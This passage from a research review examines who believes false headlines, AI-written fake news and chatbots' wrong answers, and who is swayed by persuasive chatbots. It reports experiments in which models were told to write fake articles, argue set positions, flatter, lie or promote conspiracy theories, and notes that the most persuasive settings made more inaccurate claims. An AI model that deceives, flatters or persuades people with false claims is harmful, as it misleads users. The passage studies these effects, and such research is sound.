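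This would still leave a difference between the studies. If response bias is ignored, the MIST averages imply a gap of about 0.7 in d′ between the least and most educated groups. Some of that gap is due to age, because many in Generation Z had not yet finished their education. Sultan and colleagues also had to group inconsistent records of schooling into three levels and fill in missing values with averages, which tends to weaken any association.

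The MIST result is the better guide to which groups believe false headlines, though the size of the difference it found is doubtful. An estimate used for this purpose should not be adjusted for analytical thinking, because people with less schooling are just as misled whatever the reason. Finding out whether more years of school would help requires a different kind of study, because neither of these can separate the effect of what schools teach from differences in who stays in school.

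### Why older people still see and share more false news

A headline test shows everybody the same items. In daily life, people choose what to read and pass on, and records of that behaviour give a less favourable picture of older adults. During the 2016 US election campaign, Guess, Nagler and Tucker found that Facebook users over 65 shared false stories at more than twice the rate of the next oldest group. Sharing was uncommon overall. About 8.5% of their respondents shared any misinformation, according to *Who shares fake news on social media?*

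Lyons and colleagues could compare judgment and behaviour in the same people because 4,484 of their 2018 respondents let YouGov record their web browsing. Over-60s were 5 percentage points more likely than under-30s to visit a dubious news site, after adjustment for political interest, knowledge and other traits. They also read more mainstream news, but dubious sites made up a larger share of their news visits too, so reading more news doesn't fully explain the difference. In each of the three surveys, at least 90% of respondents visited no dubious sites.

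Part of the explanation is what those sites publish. Researchers classify whole websites as dubious, and many of these sites publish both false stories and hyperpartisan ones (heavily slanted accounts of real events). Headline tests usually leave out the slanted stories. When Lyons and colleagues included some, people over 60 were worse than people under 30 at telling them from mainstream news, by about 0.17 points on the four-point scale.

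Older people's scepticism also depends on whether a story favours their own party. Over-60s rated mainstream headlines 0.28 points lower than under-30s when the story did not favour their party, but about the same when it did. For false headlines, the gap shrank from 0.22 points to 0.07 when the story favoured their party. When respondents rated headlines again some weeks later, over-60s believed false stories that suited their party slightly more than under-30s did. A test with equal numbers of stories for each side averages out this effect, but people who mostly read their own side's news mostly see stories they are inclined to believe.

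Poor digital skills are the more familiar explanation for why older adults share more misinformation. Lyons told a Harvard audience in autumn 2025 that digital literacy falls with age, while understanding of how journalists produce news rises (the Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026)). Repetition may also contribute, since having seen a headline before sways older people more than younger ones, according to *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (2023). This effect is too small to explain most of the difference in sharing.

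The pattern may not hold outside the United States. In surveys from Germany and the United Kingdom, younger respondents shared fake news more often than older ones, according to *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news*. American party politics could explain the contrast, but so could the method, since survey answers can differ from behavior. In six countries in sub-Saharan Africa, *Who shares fake news on social media?* found that far fewer people actually shared a false vaccine story on Facebook than said they would.

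The newest American study, *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026), linked a survey of 1,059 adults to four weeks of their browsing, probably from late 2023. Only 13% visited any low-credibility health site, and these visits made up 3% of health browsing, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. Low-credibility sites made up a much larger share of older adults' health browsing, so their greater need for health information cannot explain the age difference. Lyons says this difference is far larger for politics. Most visitors to low-credibility health sites went to them directly or came from other unreliable sites, rather than through Google or Facebook.

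The university also reports that the top tenth of participants made more than three quarters of the visits. Only 13% of participants visited at all, so the top tenth would have made about 77% of the visits even if every visitor had gone equally often. The reported share is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a few heavy users.

People who judge cancer headlines more accurately are less likely to visit unreliable health sites, even when compared with others of similar age. In October and November 2023, Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, had 593 Americans judge 18 headlines about cancer and examined their web browsing. After adjustment for age and education, each additional correct answer went with a 1.8-point lower chance of visiting a low-credibility health site. Confidence made no clear difference once the researchers accounted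 for actual ability. People who judge headlines badly may fail to recognise unreliable sites, but reading those sites may also have taught them false things about cancer.

### When a language model writes the falsehood

GPT-2 wrote the fake headlines in the MIST, so the gaps between generations and education levels already apply to falsehoods written by AI. But GPT-2 is an early model, and it wrote only headlines for the test. Current models can write whole articles or alter a true one so that very little looks wrong.

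*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) tested whether local knowledge helps people detect false news written by AI. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ten true reports from South African news outlets as false versions of similar length and tone. In 2025, 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities, including Germans, Bulgarians and Zimbabweans, rated all 20 articles from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true"). Half of the South Africans read news about their country at least weekly, compared with 15% of the others.

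The researchers published how far the ratings fell from the ideal answers. Converted back to the original scale, the averages are:

| | Fake articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| Other nationalities | 3.19 | 2.92 |

Both groups rated the fake articles slightly more credible than the true ones. The South Africans rated both kinds higher than the other group did, which points to greater trust in the news rather than better discernment. Schlippe and colleagues, however, conclude from the higher ratings for true articles that familiarity with a country helps people to verify authentic news. The gap between fake and true ratings was 0.19 points smaller among the South Africans, but chance could easily produce a difference that small with so few people and articles.

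One pair of articles suggests why local knowledge helped so little. The true report describes a provincial police commissioner who accused senior officials of working with a criminal syndicate. GPT-4o's fake version kept most of this and added unnamed insiders who attributed the accusations to a grudge over a missed promotion. A South African who remembered the story would recognise nearly all of the fake version and have little way of knowing that the insiders' claim was invented. In line with this, people who read South African news more often tended to make fewer mistakes about true articles but more about fake ones. South Africans also cited personal knowledge of the topic as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

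The experiment cannot show whether the age pattern for headlines holds for such articles, because two thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24 and none was over 54. The researchers also did not compare levels of education. If older people judge headlines well because they know more about the world, they should lose much of that advantage when the false part of a story is a plausible detail that few readers could know is false. Their scepticism would still make them less likely to believe the fake version, but also less likely to believe the true one. A direct test would recruit people of all ages and levels of schooling and show each person either a genuine story or the same story with one invented detail.

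Readers can also judge a story by its publisher. In the pooled headline experiments, discernment (d′) was 0.44 higher when the headline appeared with its source, slightly more than the difference associated with a 31-year difference in age. This clue doesn't depend on how well the text is written, so it should remain useful against AI-written news unless the forger also imitates a trusted outlet.

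## Who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer?

People who trust AI are much more likely than others to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, and people who reason well are less likely to. Knowing about AI seems to offer less protection, though this depends on how researchers measure that knowledge. The main experiments did not analyse age or schooling, so they cannot show whether the patterns for portraits and headlines also apply to chatbot answers.

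### Puzzles with a chatbot on hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the results depend little on how often it would have been wrong by itself, because the researchers scripted its errors.

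Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. Of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, including those where participants left the chat closed, they followed it on roughly four in ten.

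The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The third had 450 participants online, who each solved one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison. About half of the online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | First experiment | Third, no pay or feedback | Third, pay and feedback |
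|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed, if chat opened | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed, if chat opened | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, correct answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong answers lowered it by 14. At those rates, a chatbot would raise the average score if it were right more than 36% of the time. This one was right half the time, so relying on it was reasonable on average.

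Time pressure lowered accuracy on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on those puzzles was 20.4% without the limit and 12.1% with it.

### How many correct answers did the chatbot cost?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still working out the rest. But the experiments didn't measure how hard people thought about their answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the obvious one, which many people give without any help, so the 73.2% overstates the chatbot's influence.

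The first experiment allows a rough correction, because participants were randomly assigned to have a chatbot or not. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, but participants opened the chat for only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat had no effect, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did open it. For every 100 times someone asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times, but it made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved only about 27 times. That is still a large effect for a brief explanation on a screen.

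Pay and feedback made people more selective. Those who received them rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group that received neither, and followed slightly more of its right answers. If they had simply been more suspicious, they would have followed fewer right answers too. However, they also solved far more puzzles without the chatbot, so many of them may have rejected a wrong answer because they had already worked out the right one. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with about 12 points for the other group. Each person solved only one puzzle unaided, so this difference could easily be chance.

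### Trust, reasoning and liking for effort

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about how much they enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition"). They also took a two-minute reasoning test. Shaw and Nave estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would follow a wrong answer rather than correctly overrule it. The last column below applies those estimates to someone who would otherwise follow wrong answers 79% of the time, the overall rate excluding failed attempts to overrule them.

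| Trait one standard deviation higher | Odds multiplied by (95% interval) | Chance of following |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.36 (2.95–6.46) | 94% |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) | 63% |
| Reasoning ability | 0.37 (0.26–0.51) | 58% |

Trust in the chatbot is the best-supported predictor of accepting its wrong answers, since it predicted this in every experiment that reported the link. In the first experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more also opened the chat more often, so they saw more wrong answers, and they accepted a larger share of those they saw. But participants rated their trust only after using the chatbot, and having just copied several answers may have led some to report more trust.

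Need for cognition is a weaker predictor than it appears in the table. In the first experiment, it did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot once they had opened the chat. A second pooled analysis, which also included puzzles where people left the chat closed, measured how much people's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. That dependence was only slightly weaker among people with a higher need for cognition (odds ratio 0.83, compared with 0.69 for reasoning ability and 2.81 for trust).

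A simple explanation for the result on reasoning ability is that people who can solve a puzzle themselves can check the chatbot's answer against their own. The result also matches the evidence on headlines, where analytical thinking predicted discernment much better than education did. Reasoning may therefore be one of the few abilities that help with more than one kind of AI error. But a puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, and a question about tenancy law does not, so someone who asks a chatbot about a notice period cannot work out the correct answer by reasoning alone.

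### Learning that a chatbot is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot as they use it. They asked questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and recorded each participant's answer before any advice to see who changed their mind. In the first experiment, 123 American students discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations.

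On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's original answer. Among students for whom it had always been right, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The researchers had picked a question on which the student felt unsure, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, 61% is high for a model that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. The students had noticed the errors, rating how often the model had said incorrect things at an average of 5.6 out of 7 for the always-wrong version and 3.0 for the always-right version, on a scale starting at 1.

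People needed feedback to tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one. Across four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback followed a model with a helpful record 67% of the time and one with an unhelpful record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so an unhelpful record did not reduce a model's influence. Most everyday questions resemble the situation without feedback. The tenant may not discover the mistake until the landlord objects, and someone who gets poor career advice may never find out.

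Participants with a high need for cognition resisted best, which is some evidence from a different task that the trait helps. However, the model was instructed to persuade people, unlike an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake. An ordinary chatbot's errors might be easier to resist, or harder to notice because there is no attempt to persuade.

### Feeling sure after using ChatGPT

People check less when they feel certain, and a chatbot can make them feel certain even when they are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with a chatbot and 65.3% among those without. Chatbot users' confidence did not reliably fall when they happened to get more wrong answers from it. Their accuracy averaged about 51%, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 26 points, compared with 20 points for people without a chatbot. *AI advice suppresses people's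 willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied how well people judge their own work after using an AI. They gave Americans 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. ChatGPT ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which averaged only 13.65 out of 20 by itself, so the scores below are out of date as a guide to what people achieve with current AI.

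| | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI (207) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

The second study offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate, but people who used AI still overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points, as did those who worked without it. The table therefore shows that people did better on the test with ChatGPT but were no better at judging how they had done. It does not show that ChatGPT made them overestimate their scores more.

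Part of the error came from overrating ChatGPT. In the first study, participants thought it would have solved 17.7 of the questions by itself, about 4 more than it could. About 59% described an approach the researchers classed as highly trusting, such as pasting in the question and taking the answer. Participants' confidence did little to help them find the mistakes, since it averaged 82 out of 100 on correct answers and 77 on wrong ones.

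Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves more than stronger ones do, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Whenever luck affects scores, it produces some gap of this kind, because unlucky people end up in the lowest group. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this and found no Dunning-Kruger effect among ChatGPT users, although they found one in earlier data from people without AI. This suggests that when people use the same AI tool, poor self-knowledge is less concentrated among those who reason badly.

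### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants in the first Aalto study also filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their own AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of what AI does and how to judge it. Those who claimed more technical understanding scored no better than others but overestimated their scores more. The correlation was small (0.21), accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, showed no clear link with overestimation. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. Alternatively, people who think highly of themselves may claim both a good understanding of AI and a good test score.

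Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, seem to point the other way. Using data from several countries and six further studies, they found people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Differences in how capable or ethical people considered AI did not explain this. Instead, those who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The pattern changed for tasks that do not seem to require such qualities, according to Longoni's summary of the paper, as one would expect if awe is the cause.

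These findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds*, Tully and colleagues measured literacy as objective knowledge and receptivity as interest in having AI complete tasks. The Aalto researchers used self-rated literacy, and everybody in their ChatGPT groups had to use the AI, so willingness to use it played no part. People who know little about AI may be eager to use it, and those who claim to know a lot may still overrate the result when they do. Eagerness affects how many errors people encounter, and poor self-assessment affects how many of those they go back to check. Neither study measured how often people with high or low literacy accepted a wrong answer.

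A study of web search, described below, comes closer to doing so. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots and related terms answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. This conflicts somewhat with the Aalto result, though getting an answer right and estimating a total score are different skills. Researchers would need to test people's AI literacy, instead of relying on self-ratings, to settle whether knowledge about AI reduces over-trust.

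Knowledge of the subject is probably more useful, because an expert already has an answer to compare with the chatbot's. In an experiment on tutoring, tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Tutors may also care more about getting such a task right, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Experts can also lose their skill. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who perform endoscopies could get worse at unaided diagnosis after relying repeatedly on an AI.

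### What makes people check?

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, apparently in 2025. Each question came with an answer already on the screen from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could use a web search button beneath the chatbot or visit any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

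People trusted the chatbot too much even when they could open a search engine with one click. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a reason to check. Neither habit uses effort well, because neither focuses checking on the doubtful answers.

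Tone also had an effect. Half of the participants saw answers that the researchers had rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and a greeting that called the question amazing. These participants agreed with wrong answers more often than those who saw the same content in a neutral style.

People who consulted another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, tended to answer more accurately. Visiting ordinary websites made no such difference. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake. For example, when participants were asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito. Websites can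 still be useful for other questions, and the tenant who needs to know a notice period would probably do better with a government website. People who seek out a second AI may also differ from those who don't, so the study cannot show that a second opinion caused the higher accuracy.

Most people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans between 8 and 14 May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a collaboration between Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seven in ten said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other online sources.

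This is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully claim to check some of the time, and people may exaggerate a habit that sounds responsible. The survey also covered all kinds of AI output, whereas participants in the puzzle experiments had to decide on one answer at a time. People can therefore know that AI makes mistakes and still often accept particular ones, just as Jones's students knew that their adviser was usually wrong and still followed it.

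The survey also shows why familiarity is hard to interpret. After adjustment for use and attitudes, people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results and 2.6 times the odds of expecting frequent mistakes, compared with people who had barely heard of it. Regular users may have learned that AI is often useful and sometimes wrong, which is a reasonable view, but they can't tell from that alone which answers to check.

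### Age and schooling

None of these experiments directly compares how often older and younger people, or people with more and less schooling, accept wrong answers. Shaw and Nave measured attitudes and reasoning, and name age as a question for future research. Jones and colleagues' first two experiments used students, whose average age was about 21. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' web search study were 19 to 78 years old, and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, but the study's main models left out both age and schooling.

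Two studies offer indirect evidence on whether age matters. In the web search study, older participants rated their knowledge of chatbots slightly lower (a correlation of −0.20), and people who gave lower ratings did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Both links are far too weak to produce a large age gap. In the American survey, demographic details, including age and income, accounted for less than 4% of the variability in who trusts AI results and who expects mistakes. If trust is the best predictor of accepting wrong answers and hardly varies with age, age differences in acceptance may be small too. But people of the same age who trust AI equally can still differ in how well they reason or how much they know about a topic.

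*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that patterns of AI use on maths problems varied with age among pupils and students, and interpreted these patterns as cognitive surrender. The study was about time spent and knowledge retained, so a pupil who copied a correct answer would also count as surrendering. It does not show which age group is more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Researchers could do some of the missing analysis without a new experiment, because Fernandes and colleagues recorded their participants' age and education and have published their data. Others could use it to check whether either is related to how much ChatGPT users overestimate their scores.

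## Who changes their mind after talking to a persuasive chatbot?

One conversation with a chatbot arguing for a political position shifts people's views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift fades within months. People who initially disagree with the chatbot move furthest. The evidence on age, schooling and trust in AI is much weaker, because it comes mostly from analyses that researchers had not planned in advance.

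### The average effect

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 to discuss politics with one of 19 language models, ranging from models small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They knew they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

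The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points. Much of this effect does not require a conversation, since a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 points for talking to the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or 3 to 4 points.

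Tailoring arguments to the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. On average, this personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, according to the version of their paper accepted by *Science*. This is evidence against the common fear that AI persuades mainly by finding each person's weak spot. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

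### More claims and more errors

The more factual claims a chatbot made, the more it persuaded. Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

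The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average of all settings | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

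At these rates, an average conversation would contain about one inaccurate claim, and the most persuasive kind would contain between six and seven. The most persuasive kind also has 16.5 more claims in total, which at 0.30 points each could account for about 5 of the additional 6.5 points of persuasion.

The false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no clear difference. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too little to show whether made-up information persuades people. Models may make false claims because they run short of solid evidence when they have to produce a lot of it quickly.

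Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models this instruction in August 2025. It made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive and the other three slightly more so. In the same experiment, conversations with AI raised the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

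The side a chatbot takes can also affect how many false claims people hear. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that in experiments on elections in 2024 and 2025, described below, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. The experimenters had instructed the chatbots to stick to the facts.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

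*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with competitive debaters and people who argue professionally. Between October 2025 and May 2026, participants exchanged typed messages with a partner who tried to change their mind, usually about a British policy. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or one of six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

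| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not reliably improve their results. The AI had the advantage because it wrote faster and at greater length, producing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

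In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So lasting influence would probably require repeated conversations.

### Why being persuaded is not an error

These effects do not measure mistakes, since someone who changes their mind because a chatbot told them something true and relevant has learned something. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. There is an AI error to detect only if the chatbot said something false or misleading, and a discerning listener would then be persuaded less than by an accurate argument.

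On average, people show little sign of resisting an AI's false arguments more than its true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, large changes of belief were more common after debunking, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

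The experiments against human persuaders included a more direct test, in which participants rated after each conversation how far their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. Few people could have checked many of the claims, because dozens arrived within a quarter of an hour and looking anything up meant interrupting a live conversation.

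A group whose views change more after talking to a chatbot may be more open to all arguments, good or bad, rather than worse at noticing errors. To measure discernment, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an accurate or an inaccurate chatbot, then compare how much each chatbot changed people's views within each age and education group.

### People who disagree have further to move

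A person's starting opinion is the best-supported predictor of how much a chatbot will change it. In the 2025 British experiments, the effect was 15.2 points among people who disagreed at first and 9.4 points overall. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who opposed the position beforehand supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. People who already agree move less partly because the scale is capped, so someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points.

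Those experiments also tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener, including demographic, political and psychological ones, changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially relatively opposed and 3.7 among those who were relatively favourable. It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). There was no sign that the lead was larger in any one age group. Because the experiments compared AI with humans, these results would not show whether a trait makes people easier for both to persuade.

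Some opinions are also harder to change than others. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models were no newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. Americans who had talked to a pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to a pro-Harris one. In Canada, the gap between people who had talked to the chatbots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre was 10.0 points. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one chatbot moved people by about half as much on average.

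The same team also asked Massachusetts voters about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. Even the 99 people who strongly opposed it moved 14.8 points towards it compared with a control group. With so few people, though, the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24. People can apparently hold an extreme view on an unfamiliar question without holding it very firmly, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before.

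### Trust in Canada, age in Poland

To find out which voters moved most, Lin and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method built from many decision trees. Each tree divides participants into smaller and smaller groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that makes the chatbot's effect differ most between the two groups. A single tree would reflect many chance patterns in its sample, so the method averages many trees, each built on a different random portion of the data. The average estimates the chatbot's effect on a person with any given combination of traits.

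The researchers ranked the traits by how often the trees split on them, weighting each split by how early it came. Then, using participants whose data hadn't been used to grow the trees, they varied one trait at a time while holding the others at their median values. In Canada, general trust in AI ranked first among 19 traits, and people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. In Poland, age ranked first among 18 traits, and older people changed their minds less. Education was on both lists but ranked lower.

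Both analyses were exploratory, and Lin and colleagues had not committed to them before collecting the data. Some trait has to come first in such a ranking, even if every difference is due to chance. Forests also tend to rank traits with many possible values, such as age, above those with few, such as gender. And the top trait differed between the two countries, so neither result confirms the other.

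The Canadian analysis also had few participants. Its sample of 766 was enough to estimate the average effect to within about 2.5 points either way. If the sample were split into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, then by a rough calculation the effect would have to differ between them by about 5 points, half the size of the average effect, for an ordinary statistical test to detect the difference. Correcting for the 19 traits examined would raise that threshold.

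The Canadian result is more believable than the Polish one because trust in AI was also the best-supported predictor of accepting a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. The Polish result has less support, but if it holds up, older people are harder for a chatbot to persuade even though they are worse at recognising AI-generated portraits. This would not mean that they judge a chatbot's arguments better, since they may simply have had more elections in which to settle their views.

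### Experience with AI

In an experiment in China, a chatbot was less persuasive to people who reported more experience of using AI, and to those with more trust in scientists. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 813 people discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3, before late September 2025. Their average attitude towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no clear difference overall, but among the 556 participants with the more negative view of the food's risks, people who claimed more knowledge were persuaded slightly more.

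Xi and colleagues suggest that regular users listen more critically because they have seen AI fail, while conceptual knowledge makes people more trusting. A simpler explanation is that people who started with worse opinions of the food had more room to improve. People with more AI experience or more trust in scientists already had better opinions before the conversation. Within the wary group, those who claimed more AI knowledge started with worse opinions. In all three cases, the people who started with worse opinions changed more. After the conversation, the difference in attitude associated with AI experience was about half as large as before.

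The participants also don't represent China's population well, since 94% had some college education and only 2% were over 55. They rated their own AI literacy as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether experience with AI makes people harder to persuade.

### Suspecting the chatbot of bias

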